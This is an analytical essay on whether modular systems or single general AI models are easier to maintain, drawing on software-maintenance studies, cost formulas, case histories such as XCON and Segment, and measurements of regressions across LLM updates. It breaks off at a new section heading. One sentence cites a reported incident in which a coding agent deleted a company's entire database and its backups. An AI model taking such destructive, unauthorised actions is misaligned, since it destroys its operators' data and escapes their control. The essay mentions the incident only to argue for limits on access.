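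Sutton's argument is about performance, and a company might accept a slightly worse system that it can correct easily. The argument also applies to some boundaries more than others. Designers who split a driving system into seeing, predicting and steering are guessing how the problem divides, and training may find a better division. The shop's refund window involves no such guess because the shop sets it, and more computing power would not help a model discover what the shop will decide next month. The argument therefore gives a strong reason not to divide a model's reasoning by hand, but only a weak reason to put a company's rules and records inside the model.

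Another reason to keep abilities together is transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another. Drexler thought modular systems could get the same benefit by sharing components. For example, children who run after balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a separate model of human behaviour, trained in many settings, would prepare a self-driving car better than road data alone. But a general model with broad training data can learn the same thing. And if many services rely on one model of human behaviour, a change to it may affect them all, which brings back much of the coupling the designers wanted to avoid.

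When two tasks share weights, training on one can improve performance on the other (transfer) or worsen it (interference). Giving each task its own weights prevents both, so separation is most attractive when little transfer is likely, as between writing polite replies and adding up refunds.

### Where code and weights differ

Programmers have to understand code before they can change it safely, and modules reduce the amount they have to read. Developers train weights without reading them, so tangled weights do not slow them down in the same way. For this reason the blogger Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, suspected that modularity "seems less important" for machine learning.

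Developers have to test a model after changing its weights, because they cannot tell from the change what else it will affect. In ordinary code, a programmer can often show that one file does not depend on another. In a dense network, almost any weight can influence almost any output, so a measure like propagation cost would be close to 100 per cent for every such model and would not show how far a particular change spreads in practice. The analogy with software gives good reason to test a general model widely after each change, but much less reason to expect each change to do more damage than the last.

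Weights are also easier to replace than code. Owners of a decayed program are reluctant to start again because people would have to redo years of work. A developer that has kept its training data and procedure can produce new weights without anyone writing them by hand, and the new weights will not contain the damage from earlier patches. Hanson's claim that heavily modified systems become ever harder to modify therefore does not apply directly to weights.

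Retraining has limits as a remedy. Pre-training is so slow and expensive that developers patch their models between runs. The new model may also differ from the old one in many ways, which can disrupt products built on it. The data, training code and tests carry over from one model to the next, and they can decay like any other software. People read and edit them, so the usual argument for modular software applies to them directly.

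AI may also make ordinary code easier to maintain. If a coding model can trace every dependency in a tangled program and revise forty files at once, much of the work that modules save becomes easy. That would weaken the premise that large undivided systems are hard to change. But the same ability makes modular systems easier to build and maintain. Singh and colleagues suggest having large models draft the rules, data formats and tests in advance, and having people check them before use.

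Boundaries are still useful when editing takes little effort. Singh and colleagues cite an April 2026 news report about a coding agent that deleted a company's entire database and its backups. Limits on what a program may touch help whether a person or a model does the editing. The option value that Clark and Baldwin described also does not depend on who writes the redesigns.

### When a modular system pays for itself

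Singh and colleagues also offer a formula for choosing between the two designs. For a system that answers *N* queries, they write the total cost as

*J* = *C*_build + *N* × *C*_run + *N* × *λR* + *C*_ops.

Here *C*_build is the cost of building the system and *C*_run the cost of running it for one query. *R* is the risk of failure on each query, *λ* is the cost of a failure, and *C*_ops is the operating overhead. A modular system usually costs more to build and may save money on each query, so it breaks even after

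*N*\* = extra build cost ÷ (running cost saved per query + error cost saved per query).

Suppose the modular version of the shop's assistant costs 60,000 dollars more to build and saves 2 cents per query in running costs. It also prevents two failures per thousand queries, each of which would have cost 5 dollars, and so saves another cent per query. Then *N*\* = 60,000 ÷ (0.02 + 0.01), or 2 million queries. At 10,000 queries a day, the shop recovers the money in 200 days. At 100 a day, it would need more than fifty years, which illustrates why Singh and colleagues recommend a single large model for low volumes.

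The operating overhead is part of the total cost, but Singh and colleagues leave it out of the break-even point. For maintenance it is the most important term, because it includes the upkeep of the interfaces. Somebody has to keep the rules, the router and the tests consistent with each other, and adjust the other parts when a supplier changes a model. To put this back, let *B* be the extra build cost, *s* the total saving per query, *u* the extra upkeep per month and *q* the number of queries per month. Then

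*N*\* = *B* ÷ (*s* − *u*/*q*).

At 300,000 queries a month, extra upkeep of 6,000 dollars a month reduces the saving per query by 2 cents. The break-even point rises from 2 million queries to 6 million, which the shop reaches after twenty months. With extra upkeep of 9,000 dollars a month, the modular system never pays for itself. But if modular upkeep is 3,000 dollars a month cheaper, as the argument for modular systems implies it could be, the break-even point falls to 1.5 million. Singh and colleagues report no upkeep measurements, so readers can't use the formula to tell which case is typical.

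The calculation also assumes that prices and failure rates stay the same. If the general model becomes cheaper and the saving in running costs falls from 2 cents to half a cent, the original break-even point doubles to 4 million queries. Extra parts such as a router can also introduce failures, which reduce the saving from fewer errors or turn it into a loss. If a supplier withdraws one of the models within the twenty months, the shop may have to pay for part of the building work again.

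## Statistical studies of software maintenance

Singh and colleagues had no upkeep figures to put into their formula, but companies that write ordinary software keep detailed records of their maintenance work. A version-control system records who changed which file, when, and by how many lines. An issue tracker often shows whether the change fixed a bug or added a feature. Researchers can compare these records with a map of the dependencies between files to test whether tangled code takes more work to maintain.

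### Eight releases at one company

Sturtevant's MIT doctoral thesis, *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (2013), contains one of the most detailed tests. He studied the C++ code in eight successive releases of a commercial product owned by a company he calls Iron Bridge Software. That code grew from about 10,000 files to 14,000 over the period.

For each file, Sturtevant counted the files that depend on it and the files it depends on, directly or indirectly. Both counts split into low and high groups with a clear gap between them, so he sorted the files into four classes, one for each combination of low and high.

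| Class of file | Files that depend on it | Files it depends on | Expected bug fixes, compared with a peripheral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral | Few | Few | 1 |
| Utility | Many | Few | 1.5 times |
| Control | Few | Many | 2.4 times |
| Core | Many | Many | 3.4 times |

Most core files belong to large cycles, like the ring of six files in the earlier example. The core grew from 35 to 49 per cent of the files over the eight releases, which fits Lehman's law of increasing complexity.

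Long files and frequently changed files need more bug fixes whether they are in the core or the periphery, so Sturtevant used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He held constant each file's length, its age, the number of other changes to it in the same release, and the number of separate paths through its most complicated function. The coefficient for core files is 1.226, which in this kind of model means that being in the core multiplies the expected number of fixes by e^1.226, or about 3.4. This is the basis for the thesis's claim that defect density differed threefold. A file of average length with simple code needed about 0.06 bug fixes per release at the periphery and 0.20 in the core, a difference of about one fix every seven releases.

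Sturtevant measured productivity as the number of lines of code each developer added or deleted during a release. He compared each of 178 developers with their own output in other releases, because comparing different developers would mislead if the company gave its hardest code to its best people. He also controlled for experience, managerial status, and how much of the work went into bug fixes, new files and complicated functions. Developers produced fewer lines in releases where they worked more in the core.

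The thesis puts this loss at 50 per cent, but its detailed estimates are lower. For a developer with the usual mix of features and bug fixes, predicted output falls by 33 per cent, from 5,359 lines per release with no work in the core to 3,594 with all of it there. The drop is 43 per cent for a developer who only adds features and 44 per cent for one who only fixes bugs. Sturtevant argues that the real loss is larger than any of these, because core code has more bugs and developers write far fewer lines when they are fixing bugs. But on his coefficients, the total loss would reach 50 per cent only if the share of a developer's lines that goes into bug fixes rose by 27 percentage points, and he did not estimate how much it does rise.

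A company could not move all its work out of the core. If a typical developer's share of lines in the core fell from 70 per cent to 50, the same model predicts about 8 per cent more output. Lines of code are also a crude measure of output. Ten lines that repair a central file may be worth more than a hundred routine lines elsewhere. If so, the method overstates the loss.

The result on staff turnover is the least secure. It rests on 108 developers, of whom 17 left during the eight releases or the following four years. The claim of an "order-of-magnitude" increase comes from the model's estimates that a developer who never works in the core has a 2 per cent chance of leaving and one who always does has a 31 per cent chance. Because so few developers left, the 95 per cent ranges are wide, from almost zero to 14 per cent for the first estimate and from 15 to 51 per cent for the second. The analysis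 also compares different developers with one another, without data on their salaries or performance ratings. Sturtevant acknowledges that the best developers may both work in the core and get the best offers from other companies.

### Other reasons why tangled code has more bugs

Many parts of a product tend to depend on the code that does its most important work. Customers also use that code heavily, and they find more bugs in functions they use often. Such code would have both many dependencies and many reported bugs even if the dependencies did no harm.

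Sturtevant's controls deal with part of this problem. Among otherwise similar files, older ones needed fewer bug fixes, so age does not explain his result. He also controlled for the number of other changes to each file, which accounts for files that developers were modifying heavily anyway. But he did not measure how often customers used each file or how hard its task was. For example, the code that schedules work for a whole product might have many bugs because scheduling is difficult, and it would still have them after a reorganisation.

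His explanation for the association is that people cannot keep track of so many indirect links. A core file can look well written in isolation, but a developer might have to follow a chain of dependencies through several other teams' code to foresee the side effects of changing it. If that is the reason, the finding applies to the ordinary code around a model, but not readily to its weights, because nobody has to read them before retraining the model.

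The thesis also compares parts of a single program. Iron Bridge released all this code together, so the peripheral and core files belonged to the same monolithic product. The results therefore favour removing dependencies inside a program, which a company can do without splitting it into services that communicate over a network. They provide no evidence for splitting it, which some companies, such as the customer-data firm Segment, have done and then reversed.

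### A larger sample at Google

A single company may be unusual, so a much larger sample from another one is useful. In *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*, Cai, He and colleagues (2025) examined 1,252 projects at Google, 642 in Java and 610 in C++. Each had at least 500 files and had received changes from at least 20 developers in the previous year.

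The team measured how much of each project's effort went into new features instead of repairs:

feature share = lines changed for features ÷ (lines changed for features + lines changed for bug fixes).

They calculated this for every week and took the median over six months. A feature share of 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the lines went into fixing bugs. They did the same calculation with hours of active coding and with the number of changes. The measure covers only about 45 per cent of all changes, because developers had linked 75 per cent to an entry in the issue tracker, and 60 per cent of those had a "feature" or "bug" label.

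Cai and colleagues then compared the three versions of the feature share with ten measures of a project's size and structure. Of the 30 pairs, five remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Projects with a higher propagation cost, meaning that a change to one file could reach a larger share of the others, devoted a smaller share of both lines and coding time to features. The feature share in lines was also lower in projects with more file cycles per line of code and in projects that misused inheritance more, whether the team counted the misuse per file or per line. Inheritance lets a programmer define one type of object as a special version of a more general type. It causes trouble when the general type also depends on its special versions, because a change to either can then affect the other.

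The remaining 25 pairs showed no significant link. Size was unrelated to the feature share, so propagation cost is probably not just a proxy for size. Cycles between folders were also unrelated to the feature share. The most awkward null result was for decoupling level, a measure of modularity that draws on Clark and Baldwin's theory of options. A program scores well on it by having many small modules that can change independently, which is close to what advocates of modular design recommend. Cai and colleagues suspect that a framework common in Google's Java projects artificially lowers the score because it uses connecting files that depend on many others. They proposed this explanation after the result surprised them and have not yet tested it.

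The ten results based on the number of changes are uninformative. Every coefficient is exactly zero and every *p*-value is exactly 1, which suggests too many projects had the same median for the method to detect any difference.

Managers would find it hard to convert the significant coefficients into money. The coefficient linking propagation cost to the feature share in lines is −1.345, on a scale where the least coupled project scores 0 and the most coupled scores 1. Moving from 0 to 1 would lower the feature share by about 134 percentage points, which is impossible, so the estimate can only describe smaller differences, such as a drop of 13 points for a tenth of the scale. The paper does not give the lowest and highest propagation costs in the sample, so a manager cannot work out what cutting propagation cost from 30 to 20 per cent would save.

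A low feature share may also reflect a project's maturity rather than waste, since a mature product needs fewer new features and its many users report more bugs. The regression controlled for programming language but not for project age, and Cai and colleagues accept that older projects could have both more structural flaws and less need for new features. Sturtevant's design handles this better because it compares files within one product and accounts for their age.

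The other half of the Google study used a company survey that asks developers how much technical debt or overly complicated code has hindered them in the past three months. For 7,200 developers who had answered at least twice, the team compared changes in their answers with changes in their work. Developers felt less hindered when more of their effort went into features, but the effect was tiny. A complete switch from bug fixes to features was associated with an improvement of about 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The team could not connect the answers to the structure of the projects, so the survey does not show that developers with tangled code feel more hindered.

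Results from outside large companies are similar, though less specific. Hansen, Jónasson and Neukirchen (2009) compared three measures of architecture with defects and download rates in 1,141 open-source Java projects and found several significant relationships.

### Removing and adding files

Maintenance includes removing and extending code as well as fixing bugs. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007), in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, also looked at removal and extension, using six major releases of a commercial product over 15 years. Tightly coupled files were more likely to survive from one release to the next. They also had more unexpected changes in their dependencies, unrelated to any function developers had added or removed. The files added in each release were less tightly coupled than the existing code.

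MacCormack and colleagues conclude that tightly coupled files are harder to remove, maintain and build on. The unexpected changes are the most direct evidence, since they were extra work that added no new function. The other two findings have simpler explanations. A file may survive because the product still needs it, and a new file may have few connections because other developers have not had time to use it.

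MacCormack and colleagues review some older studies that come closer to measuring the financial cost of maintenance. Banker and colleagues (1993) examined 65 maintenance projects on 17 systems and found that costs rose with system complexity. Barry and colleagues (2006) followed 23 applications over 20 years and found that when an application used more standard components, later modifications to it became fewer and smaller.

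### Before and after a redesign

These comparisons would all be more convincing if maintenance became cheaper after someone restructured a program. The best-known redesign in this literature is of the web browser Mozilla. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) compared Mozilla with the operating system Linux. Mozilla's first version, which came out of proprietary development, was less modular than Linux, but a deliberate redesign made it more modular than Linux. This counts against Hanson's view that heavily modified systems only get harder to modify, because the team made a large program more modular when it was already in use. But the paper compared the programs' structure, and does not establish that Mozilla became cheaper to maintain.

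Nayebi, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architecture Debt*, measured software structure and maintenance at BrightSquid, a small company that sells secure messaging to doctors and dentists. In early 2018 its developers spent 564 hours reorganising their main platform. The researchers compared the six months before with the six months after. The average bug fix shrank from 102 changed lines to 34, and the average time to fix a bug fell from 10.7 days to 7.3. Over five months, a team of the same size resolved 150 change requests on the platform, compared with 71 before. The number of reported bugs roughly doubled, from 157 to 310. The company's architect attributed the increase to new features.

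Better structure may not be the main reason for the improvement. During the reorganisation the developers also deleted a lot of obsolete code, and the platform went from 1,713 files to 711. The number of files in cycles fell from 71 to 26, but the decoupling level got slightly worse and the propagation cost stayed at 6 per cent. Because the program was smaller, that same 6 per cent meant a change to one file could affect about 43 files on average, down from about 103. Nayebi and colleagues say they cannot prove the reorganisation caused the gains. They also traced only 28 per cent of the time spent on it to the removal of structural flaws, so having less code may have helped BrightSquid as much as having better boundaries within it.

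## Case histories of systems that were split up or merged

BrightSquid's figures cover a single year. Histories of individual systems can cover much longer periods and show how well a design works as products, staff and customers change. However, the companies involved rarely measured as much.

### XCON's thousands of rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, let customers choose among hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Staff had to check that each order was complete and work out where its 90 or so parts should go. DEC tried several times to write a conventional program for this job and failed. In December 1978 it met John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who then built an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. He called it R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON.

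The first version of XCON had about 250 rules and took one person three months, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981). Five months later it had 750, because special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. In a test on 50 real orders it made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC began to use it regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Course notes from the University of Auckland give DEC's own estimate of the savings as about $40 million.

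Meanwhile, DEC was finding XCON increasingly difficult to change, though it still configured computers satisfactorily. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, counted 6,200 rules after seven years. About half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 each working day.

Much of the work of updating XCON came from changes in DEC's products, not from the program's design. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a very different system built for AT&T's telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast. A better structure could have reduced the effort each XCON update took, but not the number of updates needed.

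The system's 6,200 rules all read and altered one shared memory, which described the half-finished configuration, so the design was less modular than the separate rules made it look. Each rule had the form "if these conditions hold, do this". In each cycle, the rule language OPS tested every rule against the memory, chose one whose conditions held, and carried it out. This changed the memory, and therefore which rules applied next.

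When several rules applied at once, OPS gave priority to the more specific ones. Suppose one rule puts any unplaced disk drive in the first cabinet with room. A maintainer then adds a rule that puts an unplaced disk drive in the last cabinet with room if the order also includes a tape drive. The new rule has all the conditions of the old one plus another, so it takes priority whenever both apply. The old rule is unchanged but now acts in fewer cases, and other rules that depend on the disk drive being in the first cabinet may stop working. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs. Most would never interact, but maintainers had no simple way to tell which ones would.

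McDermott sorted the rules into groups, one for each step of the configuration, so that a rule could assume some facts about the current state. This made the rules shorter but also dependent on what earlier steps had done. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's upkeep a "nightmare". They blame rules whose purpose nobody had properly specified, and criticise systems that settle conflicts between rules by implicit conventions. The rules were separate pieces of text, but they lacked the kind of interface Parnas recommended, which would have hidden one group's decisions from the others.

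DEC responded by developing a more structured rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. The rewrite was still under way when Soloway and colleagues assessed it, so they could judge only its potential. In 1993, Wright and colleagues reported that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so the team divided the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise. They give no before-and-after figures for costs or error rates. DEC's willingness to rewrite a working program is good evidence that the old structure was expensive to maintain, but it doesn't show how much the new one saved.

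XCON's history is a warning for designs like the one Singh and colleagues propose, which keep a business's rules in ordinary code outside the model. People can read every rule in such a system, but thousands of rules can still be hard to change if they interact through shared data. AT&T's team reduced this risk by putting its product knowledge in a single store, with software that flagged many contradictions. Sales staff, engineers and customer service clerks all used that store instead of the paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs they had relied on before, which often fell out of date.

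### Segment's 140 services

In the 2010s many companies split their software into microservices, small programs that communicate over a network. Segment did this and then reversed it. The company collects data about its clients' customers and forwards it to "destinations", such as Google Analytics and other companies' marketing tools. Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018) is an account by engineers at Segment, which Twilio later bought.

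Segment launched in 2013 with one program and one queue. Each event, such as a purchase on a client's website, waited in the queue until the program sent it to its destinations. If a destination stopped responding, the program put the failed events back in the queue to try again, which delayed events for all the other destinations. In 2014 the engineers began giving each destination its own queue and service, so that an outage at one would no longer delay the rest.

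They split the source code for a different reason. At first the code for all the destinations stayed in one repository, where programmers keep a project's files and their history. If a test for one destination failed, the team had to fix it before releasing an unrelated change to another. They then gave each destination its own repository, so a failed test no longer held up changes to the others.

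The code that the destinations shared then caused a new problem. One client might label a customer's first name "firstName" and another "first_name", so the engineers wrote shared libraries to handle these variations. An improvement to a library could benefit every service, but the engineers had to test and release each service separately. *To Microservices and Back Again* (Noonan, 2020) lists ten steps for a standard release, which comes to 1,400 for 140 services. InfoQ (2020) reported from Noonan's talk that changing shared code could take a week of a developer's effort. Engineers who were short of time updated the libraries only for the destination they were working on, and eventually the services were all using different versions.

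The services were also hard to run. Some handled a few events a day and others thousands a second. The automatic scaling rules could not handle a sudden surge at a quiet destination, so the engineer on call had to add capacity by hand. Three full-time engineers spent most of their time keeping the system running, while the company added about three destinations a month. Segment's co-founder Calvin French-Owen said in a Changelog podcast interview, *Segment's transition back to a monorepo*, that by April 2017 some data was arriving 20 to 30 minutes late. The company aimed to deliver it in under ten seconds.

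The merger took about nine months. The engineers put the code for all the destinations into one repository and one service, and settled on a single version of each of 120 outside libraries. They also rewrote the tests, which had contacted the destinations' live servers and could fail over something as minor as an expired password. A new tool recorded the servers' responses and replayed them. A full run of the tests, which could have taken up to an hour, then took milliseconds, and one engineer could release a library change to every destination in minutes.

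Segment's main before-and-after figure is the number of improvements to its shared libraries. The team made 32 while the microservices were in place and 46 "one year later", an increase of 44 per cent, but the engineers do not give the length of either period. The company also grew from 26 engineers in 2016 to 89 in 2018, by Noonan's count, though she does not say how many worked on destinations.

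Segment changed its tests, queues and services together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from merging the services. Its engineers acknowledge they could have built tools to update all the services automatically. They had invested heavily in tools for starting new services, and French-Owen said this made services so easy to create that they proliferated. Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, built more of the supporting tools early on. Its *Ten Years and Counting* (2024) describes two years of work on common libraries, automation, staff training and self-service tools at the start of its decade with microservices.

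The merger also had drawbacks. A bug that crashed the code for one destination could now crash the service for all of them. Each copy of the program handled a mixture of destinations, so it was less likely to have the data it needed in its local memory. Upgrading an outside library could break several destinations at once. Segment also could no longer see each destination's backlog as easily as it could with separate services. It was still running a single program in 2020, but it had added a protective wrapper to restore some of the isolation.

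Isolation between customers did improve. When each destination had its own service, a large customer's failed events could still hold up other customers' events for the same destination. Preventing this with microservices would have required more than 10,000 of them. Segment's new queueing system, Centrifuge, instead kept a virtual queue for each combination of customer and destination, and fed them all into one program.

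French-Owen gave another reason why the original division had not worked well. Segment had expected engineers at the destination companies to maintain the code for their own products, but a single team at Segment maintained it all. In terms of Conway's law, Segment had divided its code to suit teams that never existed. The company kept microservices in other parts of its infrastructure, where it still found them useful.

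### Separate code and separate programs

Su, Li and Taibi (2024), in *From Microservice to Monolith*, searched academic papers and industry articles for other companies that had gone back to a single program. They found four: Segment, the design-software company InVision, the networking project Istio, and a monitoring service at Amazon Prime Video. They identified five reasons for going back: cost, complexity, scalability, performance and organisation. Only cost applied to all four. In their summary of Segment, they wrongly blame microservices for letting a failure at one destination delay all the others, a problem Segment had adopted microservices to fix.

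Istio manages traffic between its users' microservices, and its control plane, the part that directs the rest, originally consisted of several services too. Different teams wrote them in different programming languages. But the project always released them together under one version number, so it did the extra work of keeping them separately releasable without benefiting from it. One function also used most of the computing resources, so being able to scale the others independently had little benefit.

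Prime Video split its monitoring service into components that passed video frames to each other through Amazon's online storage, which was expensive. The tool that coordinated them hit its limit at about 5 per cent of the expected load. Amazon reported that merging the components cut infrastructure costs by more than 90 per cent. That figure covers the running costs of this one service, not maintenance or the rest of Prime Video.

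The source code could stay modular after these mergers. In Segment's merged program, the code for each destination still had its own folder, and programmers could edit one without touching the rest. The mergers ended separate deployment, the ability to release and run each part as an independent program. Separate deployment can also keep a crash in one part from stopping the others, but only if they can run without the part that failed.

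| System | Source code in distinct parts | Parts released separately | Crash in one part leaves the others running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment's microservices | Yes | Yes | Yes, between destinations |
| Segment's merged program, at first | Yes | No | No |
| Istio's control plane before the merger | Yes | No | Not reliably |
| Linux kernel | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| Microkernel system | Yes | Possible | Usually |

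### Why Linux stayed in one piece

The last two rows of the table come from an older dispute about operating system kernels. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and runs in a privileged mode with full control of the hardware. The Linux kernel runs its file systems, networking and device drivers (the code that operates individual pieces of hardware) in this mode as one program. A microkernel runs only the most basic functions in this mode, and the other services run as ordinary programs with limited powers. Linux had about 26 million lines of code in 2018, while the microkernel seL4 had about 9,000.

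Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated how much difference this makes to security. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical as of late 2017 and assessed what each would do in a hypothetical microkernel-based system with the same functions. Two of the researchers classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little documentation to classify.

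| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the kernel also has a mathematical proof of correctness, as seL4 does | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but still exposes or alters some data | 43 | 38% |
| Still critical | 5 | 4% |

For example, a faulty driver for wireless devices could let an attacker take over all of Linux. In the microkernel design, the attacker would control only that driver, which would have few permissions. But a flaw in a touchscreen driver remained critical because it let an attacker replace the phone's startup software, which runs before any kernel can block it.

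The study assumes a favourable case for microkernels, in which application programmers take full advantage of the isolation, for instance by encrypting files so that a compromised file system cannot read them. Gernot Heiser also has a stake in the result. He wrote in *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), on his blog microkerneldude, that he had spent about a quarter of a century improving microkernels. But the broad finding that separation contains damage would hold unless most of the flaws were reclassified. The study is less informative about maintenance, because somebody still has to repair a faulty driver after the microkernel has contained it.

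Microkernels had a reputation for being slow when Linus Torvalds released Linux in 1991. In a monolithic kernel, a program that asks for a service enters privileged mode and then leaves it, which takes two switches. With a microkernel, the request and reply take four of these switches, plus two between programs. Biggs and colleagues mention IBM's Workplace OS, a microkernel project from this period that failed at a cost of 2 billion dollars. In 1992, the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum called Linux's monolithic design obsolete. Torvalds conceded that microkernels were nicer in theory but replied that Linux was available now. A faster microkernel, L4, showed in 1993 that the overhead could be tiny, but by then Linux was free, usable and attracting contributors.

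Linux also gets many of the maintenance benefits of modularity without being split into separate programs. Its drivers and file systems have their own folders and use common interfaces, and users can load many of them while the system is running. The developers keep most drivers in the same repository as the kernel and do not promise to keep its internal interfaces stable. A programmer who changes an interface is expected to update every driver in the repository that uses it. This makes a badly placed boundary between modules much easier to correct than if hundreds of outside companies depended on it. People who maintain drivers outside the repository have to fix them themselves if a new version of Linux breaks them, which it may.

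### Pipelines replaced by one network

In machine translation and driving, companies merged systems by replacing several hand-built stages with one trained network. Until 2016, Google Translate worked phrase by phrase. Separate components proposed translations for short phrases, put them in order, and scored how much the result read like normal text. Google then began to replace this system with a neural network that translated whole sentences. When human raters compared the two systems on isolated, simple sentences in Google's own evaluation, the network made 60 per cent fewer errors on average.

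Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, has said that 500 lines of code replaced 500,000. The 500 lines describe the network in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The count leaves out the library, which people also have to maintain, and the work of preparing training data. The new system was harder to correct in one respect, because engineers could no longer delete a bad entry from a phrase table.

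Google merged translation between several languages into a single network, with a marker in the input to specify the target language. Translating directly between every pair of 100 languages, in both directions, would take 9,900 separate models. Translating through English would reduce that to 198, but a sentence going between two other languages would have to be translated twice. With one network, developers have far fewer models to update, and languages with few examples can benefit from what the network learns from others. A change to the network can also affect all the languages it handles.

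Tesla made a similar change in version 12 of its driver-assistance software, widely released in 2024. According to the company's release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets. Like Google's, this figure measures code removed, not labour saved. To change how the car handles four-way stops, engineers now have to retrain and retest the whole network instead of editing a rule.

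Engineers who favour splitting a driving system into separate stages want to inspect what passes between them. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, they can check whether the first stage detected her, whether the second predicted she would cross, and whether the third planned to stop. They can also write a fixed rule into the last stage, such as never entering a junction on a red light, and test it without retraining the part that recognises traffic lights.

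In 2016, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which sells driving systems with separate stages, argued mathematically that training from raw input to final action in some cases needs exponentially more examples than training the stages separately. In a simplified example, ten yes-or-no facts about a road scene can combine in 1,024 ways. Engineers who train a detector for each fact need examples of only ten facts, while a network that learns only from the driver's final actions might, in the worst case, need examples of every combination. Trained networks often do much better than the worst case, so the argument doesn't settle which design needs more data in practice. It matters most for rare and dangerous combinations, which a company may never have recorded.

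Stages can also lose information. If the first stage reports only a pedestrian's position and speed, the later ones cannot use the fact that she is looking at her phone. As a compromise, UniAD, a research system from 2023, has separate components for perception, prediction and planning but trains them together to improve the final plan. Engineers can still inspect what each component produces. But joint training can make the components depend on one another, so a developer who replaces one may have to retrain the rest.

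### Which cases companies publish

These histories are public because somebody chose to write about them, so counting the cases on each side would give a poor estimate of how often each design succeeds. Segment, for example, published arguments for both designs. Its *Why Microservices Work For Us* argues for choosing microservices "every time" for a product with high operational complexity and load, so a reader who found only that post would draw the opposite lesson from one who found only the account of the merger.

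Su and colleagues observe that the articles they collected on returning to a single program reported benefits but no shortcomings afterwards. Segment's list of trade-offs is an exception. The number of articles is also a poor guide to the number of cases, because 10 of the review's 32 sources discuss Prime Video's monitoring service. Reversals attract attention when they go against a trend. Segment's post, for example, drew more than 700 comments on the discussion site Hacker News.

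There may also be a bias in the other direction. Mendonça, Box and colleagues (2021) remark in *The Monolith Strikes Back* that few industrial reports describe microservice projects in which the pains outweigh the gains. Such projects may be rare, or companies may prefer not to publicise them. Companies also have little reason to write about systems they have neither split nor merged, though these would make the most useful comparison.

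## Experiments on changing a single model

Few of these companies recorded what each change to their software broke. With a language model, this is fairly easy to measure. Researchers give the old and new versions the same questions and count the negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. They also change one thing in a model and look for damage elsewhere. Both methods test the premise that a single general model is hard to maintain.

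### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and its successor answers 850. The new model gets 90 questions right that the old one got wrong, and 40 wrong that the old one got right. A customer who relied on those 40 answers is worse off, even though the model has improved overall. The negative flip rate is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, which here is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4 per cent. Some researchers divide by the number of questions the old model got right instead, which gives 40 ÷ 800, or 5 per cent. The 40 flips also make up 27 per cent of the new model's 150 errors.

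In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026), Sheng and Lu measured flips in five updates of open models with seven to nine billion weights. They used two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro on many subjects and GPQA on graduate-level science), two mathematics tests (GSM8K at school level and the harder MATH) and two tests of writing short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). The table gives the percentage of formerly correct answers that the new version got wrong.

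| Test | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| GPQA | 41.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| GSM8K | 2.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH | 5.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
| HumanEval | 12.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 |
| MBPP | 13.5 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 12.9 |

The new version was more accurate in 29 of these 30 comparisons, by as much as 36 percentage points, yet every comparison had flips. Some of the percentages are based on small numbers. On HumanEval, each update produced only 10 to 17 flips. The 55 per cent for Mistral on MATH represents 248 of the 449 problems that the old version had solved, on a test of 5,000.

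Guessing also inflates the multiple-choice rows, because the old model may guess correctly where the new one guesses wrongly. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among *k* options, and its accuracy is *a*, lucky guesses account for (1 − *a*) ÷ (*k* − 1) of all questions. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen2.5 answered 147 of 448 correctly (33 per cent), so lucky guesses account for about 22 per cent of the questions. Qwen3 got 63 per cent wrong, so chance alone should produce flips on 0.22 × 0.63, or 14 per cent, of the questions. That is about 63 flips, close to the 61 that Sheng and Lu counted.

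Chance would also account for all the GPQA flips in the other four updates, so the GPQA row is not evidence of damage. But on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, guessing explains only about 110 of the 365 flips between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

### Predicting which answers will break

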